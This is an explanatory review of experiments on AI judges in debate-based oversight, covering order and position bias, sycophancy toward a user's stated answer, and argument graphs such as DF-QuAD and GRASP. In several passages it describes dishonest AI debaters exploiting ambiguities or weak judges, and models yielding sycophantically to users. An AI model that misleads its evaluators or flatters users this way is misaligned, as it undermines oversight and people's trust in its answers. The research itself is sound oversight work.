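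Swapping turns 5 and 6 would help distinguish these explanations. Exactly one speech would then separate each rebuttal from its target, and side A would speak last as well as first. Side A's advantage should shrink if it came from adjacency, remain if it came from giving the first account of the case, and grow if judges also favour whoever speaks last. Two of these effects could cancel out, so the experiment would also need a version in which side B answers turn 3 before making its own accusation, which puts each rebuttal directly after its target.

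## AI judges given reordered arguments or different turns

The detective-story debates did not show whether people favour the first speaker, because no story's debate appeared in both orders. This is easier to test with an AI judge, which can read each version without remembering the other. Several experiments have given AI judges the same arguments in different orders. Others have changed how many turns the debaters take or what they can see while writing, which also changes the arguments.

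### Reversing the parties in appeal cases

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave AI judges 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in each of which at least one of the real judges had dissented. AI advocates wrote arguments for both parties. A judge model then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, and chose the winner. The study tested 20 judge configurations, mostly the same models with more and with less reasoning.

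To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1, with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. GPT-5.1 was usually much more convincing, so order should have mattered less than it would between equally good advocates. The table shows six of the 20 configurations. The last column gives the share of runs in which the model returned its most common verdict on a case when it saw no arguments.

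| Judge | Verdicts that flipped | Verdicts for the party presented first | Usual verdict without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 51.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 13.8% | 52.6% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 25.9% | 40.5% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 72% |

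Across the 20 configurations, the flip rate ranged from 11% to 58%. Large models generally flipped less than small ones, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the winner in about one trial in nine. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was no more consistent than a judge choosing at random, which would flip in half of the trials.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that, for almost every judge, reversing the order changed far more verdicts than the model's ordinary instability would. Their comparison somewhat overstates the effect of order, because a model that gives its usual verdict 92% of the time can give different verdicts in up to 15% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate is below that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 should give different verdicts in at most 6% of pairs, but it flipped in 18% when the order was reversed. So order clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 but may not have affected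 Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closer control would repeat each prompt in the same order with the arguments included, as Shaik and colleagues did with their four small judges.

These cases have no agreed right answer, so the flip rates can't show whether one order led to better verdicts. The rates would probably be lower in easier cases.

### A preference for one position, or plain instability

Some judges flip their verdict when the parties swap places because they favor whichever party comes first, or whichever comes second. Others flip in both directions because they can't decide. The percentages in the table are enough to distinguish the two, because the same position wins twice in a pair of verdicts that flips, while each position wins once in a pair that doesn't.

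The figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget flipped its verdict in 21 of 116 pairs, and in 18 of those the party presented second won both times. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning flipped 67 times, with 35 flips favouring the first position and 32 the second. Its verdicts were the least stable of all, but because it had almost no preference for a position, an experiment that reported only how often the first party won would have made it look like one of the fairest judges.

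Suttle and Lillis report a significant preference for a position in eight configurations, but their table shows seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't among the seven. Their test treats every verdict as independent, but pairs that don't flip always split evenly between the positions, whatever the judge prefers. In a test of only the flips, a split of 18 to 3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.0015). The published count therefore probably understates how common these preferences are.

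The order bias also differs in direction between AI judges. DeepSeek's reasoning model and the smaller Qwen model favoured the first party, while the Claude and Mistral models favoured the second. Neither a primacy nor a recency effect describes AI judges in general, so always putting the same side last doesn't correct for order.

GPT-5-nano also shows why resistance to persuasion can be a misleading sign of quality. With minimal reasoning, its verdicts depended less on which advocate had written the arguments than any other judge's did, but it reversed its initial verdict in 82% of cases when given only an argument against it. The better advocate seems to have had little advantage mainly because the model couldn't distinguish stronger arguments from weaker ones.

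### The last speaker in older debates

An earlier study, *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024), found a recency effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete. The models picked the winners of 1,300 debates from debate.org, where an audience had already voted. The researchers chose the debates so that each side spoke last equally often, and the last speaker had won half the time. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker in 64% of debates and GPT-4 in 55%.

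Nobody reordered the debates, so the two groups had different texts. The balanced sample also assumes that the audience voted on merit. Across a larger set of debates from the site, the audience chose whoever spoke last 67.5% of the time. Some of that may reflect real advantages of speaking last, such as being able to answer everything the other side had said.

The same study found two biases unrelated to the speeches. Both models favoured whichever side the instructions named second, and both were sensitive to labels. When the sides were called 1 and −1, exchanging the labels changed 589 of GPT-3.5's roughly 1,300 verdicts. A researcher who swaps two speeches therefore has to track the labels and the order in which the instructions name the sides, because an apparent effect of reading order could otherwise come from the last line of the prompt.

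### Judging both orders and averaging

The usual remedy is to show the judge both orders and average the results, as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* did in 2024. The logic is easiest to see in log odds. Suppose the arguments themselves move the judge towards the true answer by an amount c, and coming first is worth an extra b:

- True answer first: c + b
- True answer second: c − b
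- Average of the two: c

With c = 1 and b = 1.5, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 92% in one order and 38% in the other. Averaging the log odds gives 1, or a probability of 73%, which is what the judge would have given without the bias.

If the judge names only a winner, there are no probabilities to average, so a flip gives each side one vote and someone has to break the tie. Probabilities help only if they are informative, and sometimes they aren't. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers reported that in 25% of cases GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% confident even though it had reversed its decision after the swap. GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, always chose answer A, so averaging its judgments over both orders gives a tie on every question.

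Averaging the verdicts from both orders also cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes in both, such as failing to connect the engineer's test in the library dispute with the objection about the stairwell. Swapping the sides of a block layout produces another block layout, with each rebuttal still far from its claim, so the swap doesn't test whether that distance caused the mistake.

When debaters take turns, swapping the two sides' statements can put a reply before the statement it answers. Swapping works best when both sides wrote without seeing each other's latest statement, and even then the later rounds have to stay in order.

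Kenton and colleagues recommend putting the answers in random order and judging once, rather than judging both orders. In their experiments, judging both made no significant difference to average accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance. Their approach is reasonable for an experiment on hundreds of questions, where the judge's preferences for one position cancel out. It doesn't help an overseer with a single decision to make, who wouldn't find out whether the other order would have changed the verdict.

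### An objection as a follow-up or side by side

Researchers can also present the same objection in a different part of a conversation. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked eight language models multiple-choice questions and found cases where two disagreed. They then used one model's answer and reasoning as an objection to the other's. For example, Llama 4 Maverick called a sarcastic dismissal an "appeal to indignation", and the objection was DeepSeek-V3's argument that it was a "horse laugh", the fallacy of ridiculing a claim without addressing it.

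The model that had given the original answer received the objection in one of two ways. In the follow-up version, a user sent the other model's reasoning as the next message in the conversation. In the side-by-side version, a new prompt contained the question and both answers, and the model had to say which was correct. Kim and Khashabi measured persuasion with three percentages:

- F = 100 × P(final answer = objector's answer)
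- F_c = the same percentage when the original answer was correct
- F_i = the same percentage when the original answer was incorrect

The correction rate is F_i − F_c. It is high when the model gives up wrong answers but keeps right ones, and zero when it gives up both equally often.

On average, models adopted the objector's answer 56.1% of the time after a follow-up and 43.6% of the time side by side. The average correction rate was 21.1 points after a follow-up and 24.6 points side by side. The correction rates for individual models below are calculated from the paper's figures.

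| Model | Persuaded, follow-up | Persuaded, side by side | Correction, follow-up | Correction, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 11.3 | 26.3 |
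| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 22.4 | 35.8 |

GPT-4o mini was the exception, as it was persuaded significantly more often when it saw the answers side by side. The difference in overall persuasion was not significant for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini.

Side-by-side presentation lowered persuasion by 12.5 points compared with a follow-up, but raised accuracy by only an estimated 1.7 points. About half of the original answers were correct, and the objector was correct whenever the original answer was wrong. If exactly half were correct, final accuracy would be 50% plus half the correction rate, or about 60.6% after a follow-up and 62.3% side by side. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout account for the whole gain. For the other six models, the average difference in correction rate was close to zero.

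It isn't clear that the layout caused even this difference. The original answer apparently came first in both versions, so the objection's position hardly changed. But in the follow-up version, the objection came from a user and the original answer appeared as the model's own earlier message. Kim and Khashabi attribute the result to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, which depends on who is speaking. The instructions also differed, since the side-by-side prompt told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning, while the follow-up asked only for a letter. Some of the side-by-side prompt's benefit may have come from letting the model reason before it answered.

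Tone had a larger effect than either. Models accepted the user's answer 84.5% of the time when the user wrote only "The answer should be C", but 24.1% of the time when a more neutral message gave the same answer, also without a reason, and asked the model to assess it.

A separate test by Suttle and Lillis suggests that the effect of showing a judge its earlier verdict also depends on the model. They gave each judge one argument against the verdict it had reached without any arguments, either in a new prompt or as a reply in a conversation that included that verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger thinking budget, switched in 11% of cases in the new prompt and 55% in the conversation. GPT-5.1, with low reasoning, switched in 19% of cases in the new prompt and 6% in the conversation.

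*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provides better evidence for showing both cases together. In ordinary consultancy, a judge read an adviser's case for each answer separately, and the researchers averaged the two results. In double consultancy, the judge read both cases in a single prompt. The advisers came from the same model and never saw each other's arguments. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. The judge seems to have benefited from comparing the cases directly, even without rebuttals.

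### Different turn rules and extra rounds

Experiments on turns can't isolate layout, but they do show how much an AI judge gains from having more replies to read.

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of varying strength judged. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between simultaneous and sequential turns, or between three rounds and one, even though debaters in a single simultaneous round cannot directly rebut each other.

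The judges' mistakes suggest that judges fail to use rebuttals, rather than that rebuttals are useless. The researchers read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In eleven of the twelve that were logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's reasoning, but the judge failed to use it. These debates already contained the necessary rebuttal, so a different layout might have helped.

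That is less likely in the other twelve debates, which came from a set of questions about common misconceptions. In six of them, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguity in the question. The judge was inattentive in only two, where it followed the dishonest debater in focusing on part of the question.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested debates of up to six rounds about stories that the judge couldn't read. As judges, GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate throughout, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. The best results came after one or two rounds. The researchers still used three in their main experiments because a debater needs a second round to criticise the opponent and a third to defend against criticism.

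They suspect that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on, partly because honest debaters often chose poor quotations. The weaker judge may also have lost track of which replies answered which claims in a longer transcript. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each extra round both added arguments and lengthened the transcript. A researcher could test the second explanation by keeping every statement from all six rounds but regrouping them by the point they address.

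### Removing the later rebuttals

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed rebuttals more systematically. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic then read the solution and said whether it agreed and why. In the full debate, the proposer and critic wrote two more rounds of speeches before a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the short version, the judge read only the solution and the critic's first message.

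The short version left out only the later speeches. In the library dispute, it would keep the claims and first objections but drop the replies. The researchers used the same initial answers in every version, so differences in answer quality can't explain the results.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for a class combines how many of that class's solutions the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it assigns a solution to that class. Macro-F1 averages the scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so it penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions were correct, such a judge would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

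A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems. In each row below, the first model is the debater and the second is the judge.

| Task and models | Solution only | With the critic's first message | With later rebuttals too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
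| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

The critic's first message raised the score by 0.14 or more in three rows. The later rebuttals raised it in four rows and lowered it in four, never by more than 0.05. In the three pairings where debate had helped in the May study, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

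Whether debate helped gpt-oss on mathematics depends on the baseline. Elasky and colleagues count this pairing among those that debate helped, because the full debate scored 0.746 and consultancy only 0.682. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution alone. Debate seems to have kept a persuasive adviser from misleading this judge, without giving it useful information about the solution.

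The critic's message helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the three successful pairings of the May study, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's. The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, mostly summarised the disagreement instead of checking who was right. Among its correct verdicts on code, it had worked through the problem itself in only 16% to 31% of cases with a critic, compared with 67% to 82% without one.

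The critic helped less when the larger Qwen model replaced the smaller one as judge of the same code transcripts. The judge's score on solutions alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score with the critic's first message barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847, so the critic's benefit shrank from 0.185 to 0.046. Removing four passages from the smaller judge's prompt, including instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself, raised its score on solutions alone to 0.746. A layout experiment would need to keep such instructions fixed, since they can change the result as much as a large difference in layout might.

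One commenter on the June update objected that this design is closer to a grader with extra help than to an adversarial debate. The critic can agree with the solution, and nobody has to defend an answer they believe is false. Later rebuttals might matter more when a dishonest debater makes a misleading objection that only a reply can expose. The experiment also tested only verdicts. If developers rewarded models for winning debates, the prospect of a rebuttal might discourage bad arguments even if the rebuttal changed few verdicts.

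### How much room is left for layout?

A judge may ignore rebuttals partly because of where they appear, so moving them could matter even if removing them changes almost nothing. The 2026 experiment can't show whether the same replies would have worked better directly beneath the objections they answered, because the critic's speech always came after the proposer's in each round.

The cases where the critic is wrong are the most promising. On the code problems, the smaller Qwen3.5 judge had a recall (roughly, the share of solutions it labelled correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge largely accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, although the questions the critic got wrong were probably also harder. A good reply from the proposer could prevent such mistakes, if the proposer writes one and the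 judge connects it with the objection.

Critics are right more often than not in these experiments, so average accuracy over all questions could hide the benefit of a layout that helps judges when the critic is wrong. If the critic were wrong in 10% of cases and a better layout corrected the verdict in a fifth of them, accuracy would rise by only two percentage points. The layout would still be valuable if a dishonest critic later learned to exploit exactly those cases.

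Even without later rebuttals, layout can vary, because each objection in the first critique could appear beside the step it concerns. The critique always appeared as a separate message in the May and June results, so those results don't show whether this layout would help a lot or not at all.

The flip rates give a rough upper limit on how much accuracy could rise if a judge's preferences about order were removed. A flip already counts as half a correct verdict, so turning every flip into a correct one would raise average accuracy by half the flip rate. On questions with right answers, a judge with an 11% flip rate could gain at most about 6 points, and one with a 58% rate at most 29. Real gains are likely to be much smaller. When Li and colleagues averaged both orders, accuracy rose by less than one point. A layout that helped the judge understand the arguments could exceed the limit, since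 it might also correct verdicts that were wrong in both orders.

Stronger models have come out since these experiments. Larger models changed their verdicts less often in the legal cases, and the better Qwen judge relied less on the critic, so the newest judges may be less sensitive to layout on problems like these. But an overseer most needs help with problems that the judge finds hard, and on those even a strong judge may behave more like the weaker ones tested here.

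## AI judges given the structure of the argument

An AI judge may ignore a good rebuttal because it fails to connect the rebuttal to the claim it answers. Rearranging the text might help, but researchers can also supply these connections directly in an argument graph. This is an argument map that software can process, usually with a number for the strength of each statement. The judge can read the graph alongside the text, or a fixed formula can calculate the verdict from the graph.

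### A formula that ignores order

In these graphs, each statement starts with a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is before anyone responds to it. A common way to combine the scores is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. The version in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) can start with the statements that have no responses, which keep their base scores, and work back to the main claim. Each statement on the way takes two steps:

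1. Combine the strengths of all its attackers into one force, and those of all its supporters into another. Two strengths x and y combine to 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).
2. Compare the forces. If the attackers are ahead by d, multiply the base score by 1 − d. If the supporters are ahead by d, move the score a fraction d of the way up to 1.

Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, an objection to it has 0.8, and a reply to the objection has 0.9. The reply cuts the objection to 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08, which lowers the claim to 0.5 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.46. If whoever built the graph had instead filed the reply as direct support for the claim, the objection would keep its full 0.8, the reply would outweigh it by 0.1, and the claim would rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

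| Place of the reply in the graph | Final strength of the objection | Final strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Attacks the objection | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Supports the claim | 0.80 | 0.55 |

If the judge accepts claims that score above 0.5, the filing error changes the verdict. With the correct link, the claim can't end above 0.5, because defeating an objection cancels the objection's effect on the score without adding any evidence for the claim.

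The order of the statements doesn't affect the score DF-QuAD gives a claim. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) defines DF-QuAD over an arbitrary ordering of the attackers and supporters, because it combines them by multiplying, as Bayes' rule does. DF-QuAD then adjusts the claim's score much as Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model does, but it adjusts only once, after pooling all the items. Two favourable and two unfavourable items of strength 0.4 leave a claim at 0.5 in every order, whereas the belief-adjustment model gave values from 0.30 to 0.70 depending on the order.

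Order can still affect the base scores, which usually come from a language model. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), Freedman and colleagues had a model write and score arguments for and against a claim, then used a formula to calculate the result. A model that scores all the statements in one prompt may favour some because of where they appear. Scoring each in its own prompt would prevent this.

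DF-QuAD also treats supporting claims as alternatives. If the answer in the library dispute starts at 0.5 and has two supporting claims of strength 0.8, it ends at 0.98. If an objection then reduces the strength of the claim about the floor's load rating to zero, the answer falls only to 0.90, even though nobody should put shelves on a floor with an unknown rating. DF-QuAD lacks the kind of link that the Princeton students could use in their maps to show that a conclusion needed two claims together.

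### Showing a judge the text, the graph or both

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, came close to testing whether an AI judge benefits from seeing the links between arguments. They used six collections of debates, including online discussions, formal debates and US Supreme Court cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote arguments from each speaker's perspective and linked them in a graph. A second model, Perplexity Decider, gives probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text.

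| Basis of the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek reads the debate | 74.38% |
| A language model reads the extracted arguments | 73.92% |
| A language model reads the arguments and the graph | 75.07% |
| Perplexity Decider reads the debate | 76.99% |
| DF-QuAD calculates the verdict from the graph | 78.41% |

Adding the graph to the arguments raised accuracy by only about one point. Even that gain may not come from the links, because the graph also included strength scores and an initial estimate of the answer.

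The formula did better, but it relied on Perplexity Decider, which scored the arguments and supplied the main claim's base score after reading the debate. The formula beat that model's own verdicts by 1.4 points. A second layer of arguments for and against the speakers' arguments raised accuracy by only 0.09 points. This suggests that links to replies may not help much, but DeepSeek wrote the second layer, so it may have missed the debaters' real replies.

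"Accuracy" here mostly means predicting who won, such as which side gained more audience support or whether the petitioner won in court. A side can win while arguing for a false conclusion, so these results don't show that the graph helped anyone find the truth.

### Recovering the links from plain text

A judge model needs a graph less if it can work out the links between arguments itself. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, using graphs that people had already drawn for 19 small online debates and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. They removed the links, put the arguments in a numbered list in order of appearance, and asked four models, all now outdated, to rank them by strength.

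The researchers compared each ranking with one from QuAD, an older method related to DF-QuAD. When an argument has both attackers and supporters, QuAD calculates a score from each group separately and averages the two. Every argument started with a score of 0.5.

When the models were given plain instructions, the average rank correlation between their rankings and the formula's was 0.11 for both the online debates and the play. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation. Showing the models three worked examples, with the links spelled out, raised the correlation to 0.46 for the online debates and 0.35 for the play. The models did better on the play's third act, which has 11 arguments, than on the first two, which have 39 and 33.

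The worked examples also made agreement less dependent on length. With plain instructions, the correlation in the online debates was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. With worked examples, it was between 0.63 and 0.69 in every quarter. Agreement varied with an argument's position in the debate, from −0.04 to 0.31 with plain instructions and from 0.41 to 0.72 with worked examples. It did not steadily rise or fall from early to late arguments, and these figures don't show whether the models ranked early or late arguments too highly.

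Sanayei and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B each debate in five random orders. The shuffling kept the wording and the argument graph the same but could separate a reply from its target. With three worked examples, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 for the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 for the play. In the paper's sample debate, about random breath tests for drivers, four of the seven responses directly follow the arguments they address, so the original order is close to an interleaved layout. The drop is therefore some evidence that placing replies next to their targets helps a model identify the structure, though shuffling also disrupts the general flow of the discussion.

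This test measures agreement with QuAD's formula, which can differ from accuracy about the world. In the breath-test debate, one argument includes a finding that police checkpoints reduced alcohol-related crashes by 20%. An opponent objects that repeat drunk drivers are unlikely to be deterred. QuAD cuts the first argument's score from 0.5 to 0.25 regardless of whether the finding is true or the objection refutes it. A judge who knew that the research was sound would have good reason to disagree with the formula, but would score worse on the test for doing so.

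### Taking notes on one speech at a time

Long debates were hard for the models that Sanayei and colleagues tested. An earlier system, *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), was designed to make such debates manageable without drawing a graph. GPT-3.5 read one speech at a time and wrote notes on the speech's arguments and how they responded to earlier ones. For each new speech, the model saw its notes on the previous speeches but not their text, and it reached its verdict from the notes. The full system did this separately for arguments, sources and language, then combined the results.

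On 100 online debates, Liang and colleagues measured the gap between GPT-3.5's verdicts and users' votes, with 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for naming the wrong winner every time. The error was 0.51 when the model read each debate whole and 0.49 when it took notes speech by speech. Calling every debate a tie would have given an error of 0.48. Judging the three criteria separately, with the debate still read whole, reduced the error to 0.45, and the full system reached 0.42. When the full system was given the earlier speeches instead of its notes, the error was 0.44. The notes helped a little, but separating the criteria seems to have helped more.

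The other test used 22 competitive debates with four teams each. Debatrix named a winning team 52% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-4 reading the whole debate. Because 16 of the debates had two winners, random guessing would have been right 43% of the time, and always choosing the second team to speak would have been right 73% of the time. GPT-4 fell below chance because it chose the last team to speak in 56 of 66 runs. Debatrix spread its choices more evenly, but it ran on a different model, so the notes may not be the reason.

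GPT-3.5 also needed notes because most of the four-team debates were too long for it to read at once. Current models can read far more text, so notes would now have to help by organising the debate rather than shortening it.

### Scoring every pair of arguments

A judge model can also consider two arguments at a time and leave the rest to a formula. In *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scores how strongly each argument in a debate attacks every other, from 0 to 1. The formula then repeats this calculation until the strengths settle:

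strength = (1 + 0.6 × defence) ÷ (1 + attack)

Attack is the total strength of the argument's attackers, each weighted by its attack score. Defence is the same kind of total for arguments that attack those attackers. An argument with no attackers scores 1. One full-strength objection lowers the score to 0.5, and a full-strength reply to that objection raises it to 1.07. Oddly, an argument can therefore score higher with an answered objection than with no objection at all.

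Misra and colleagues built a controlled dataset, StructDebate, from 50 real debate topics. Five language models wrote 7,000 arguments, balanced between the two sides and across six themes, such as economics and law. For each topic, 40 arguments were independent of one another. The rest came from 20-argument debates in which the sides took turns and could see the earlier arguments.

When six judge models ranked the arguments directly, two judges typically disagreed on the order of a third of all pairs. With GRASP, they disagreed on 19%. Telling the judges to rank arguments by how well they survived attack didn't have the same effect, and in the turn-by-turn debates it raised disagreement to 47%, close to what random rankings would produce.

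It is less clear that the structure of replies produced the agreement. GRASP's rankings had a correlation of about −0.96 with the total attack score each argument received, so ranking arguments by how little others attacked them would give almost the same order. Each total is the sum of many scores, so some of the judges' random errors would cancel out. GRASP also raised agreement just as much for the independent arguments, which were not written as replies to one another.

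Misra and colleagues say that GRASP measures neither truth nor persuasiveness. In a test on 5,717 online debates, with attack scores from a smaller language model, GRASP's pick matched in 49.3% of cases the side that voters found more convincing.

Misra and colleagues took 152 arguments from a debate website, each with a counterpoint written specifically to answer it. Judge models gave these counterpoints an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for the other arguments on the page. But the matching counterpoint scored highest only 23% of the time, and was among the top five 67% of the time. Software that printed the highest-scoring objection beside each claim would therefore usually choose a different one from the human editors, though some of those objections may also have been good.

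### Contests between supporting and attacking arguments

*ART* (Adaptive Reasoning Trees; Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also compares arguments in pairs, but its tests used claims known to be true or false. A model writes arguments for and against a claim. A judge model scores each argument alone, then compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the more persuasive of each pair. ART turns the wins into strengths, averages them with the original scores, and applies a calculation like DF-QuAD.

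The claims came from medical exams, StrategyQA (general-knowledge questions that require several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). The table shows accuracy for the strongest model in the study, Llama 3.3 70B, which both wrote and judged the arguments. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Medical exams | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
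| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.3% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Formula without contests | 67.7% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| ART, one argument per side | 69.0% | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| ART with a second layer | 56.0% | 58.2% | 63.0% |

The contests improved on the formula alone, but the model did better when it answered the question directly. ART often helped smaller models, but the 70B model judged their arguments in those cases. Mistral 7B's score on StrategyQA, for example, rose from 59.4% to 70.0%, but the 70B judge would have scored 81.0% by answering directly. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its own arguments on the same questions, ART scored 59.2%, compared with 73.6% for step-by-step reasoning.

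The second layer, which adds an argument for and against each original argument, did the most damage, lowering ART's score by 13 to 18 points. The formula without contests lost less than one point on two sets of questions and gained six on TruthfulQA, so extra arguments aren't harmful in themselves. One possible cause is that, with only one argument per side, a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one, and any resulting error carries into the layer above. The contests also have to present two arguments in some order, which reintroduces position bias.

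### Maps beside a chatbot's answers

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that shows an argument map with each answer. The system offers four kinds of map, including graphs with strengths, and can choose one automatically. Other models check the map while the answer is being written. If most of them reject it, the original model repairs it. Users can change the numbers in some maps, add or remove arguments, and ask the model to respond.

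In one example, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request that month. The first map fails because its two supporting arguments aren't connected to the claim, leaving only the attacks. The repaired map gives the claim a strength of 40%. The researcher corrects the model's estimate of how much time is available, and the strength rises to 52%. The model then drops an objection about other commitments, and the strength rises to 63%.

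Nowak and colleagues turned off the checking and tested whether producing a map made answers less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. They ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 on three benchmarks. When the kind of map was chosen automatically, accuracy changed by between −1.9 and +0.7 points. The largest drops were on StrategyQA, where two kinds of map lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 84.6% to about 80%. The same maps lowered Claude's accuracy by less than two points.

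This shows that a model can usually provide a map with little loss of accuracy, but not that the map helps a judge. Nowak and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find more errors with it, and the earlier experiments on how people use maps had mixed results. The map also shows only the reasoning the model states, which may differ from how the model reached its answer.

### Mistakes in graphs that models build

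A formula will calculate a precise verdict even if the graph it is given is wrong. In the debates that Sanayei and colleagues used, models recovered links poorly without worked examples. Even with three examples, their average score on the small online debates was 0.71, where 1 would mean finding every link and adding no false ones. If a model gets each link right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will correctly link both an objection and the reply to it only about half the time.

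Repetition causes a different error. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter of strength 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.6. DF-QuAD lowers the claim to 0.45. If the model lists the supporter twice in different words, their combined strength is 0.75 and the claim rises to 0.575. The Deliberatorium's rule that each point should appear only once prevents this only if the model recognises the paraphrase. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making the same point in several ways.

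Another model can catch some mistakes in the graph. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) inserted defects into graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash found at least 96% of each kind of defect, including missing fields and circular support. But it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on 6% of them changed when it was given the same graph again. Ordinary software can find all these defects without false alarms, because they break fixed rules about the graph's form.

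A misplaced reply doesn't break any such rule, and Bąba and Chudziak didn't insert errors of that kind. Some of the reviewer's false alarms suggest it would be unreliable at finding them. It sometimes read a statement that blocks an argument as one that supports it, much like the mistake that moved the claim from 0.46 to 0.55. Someone has to compare the graph with the original text to catch such misreadings, so a judge who receives a graph should be able to open the passage behind each link.
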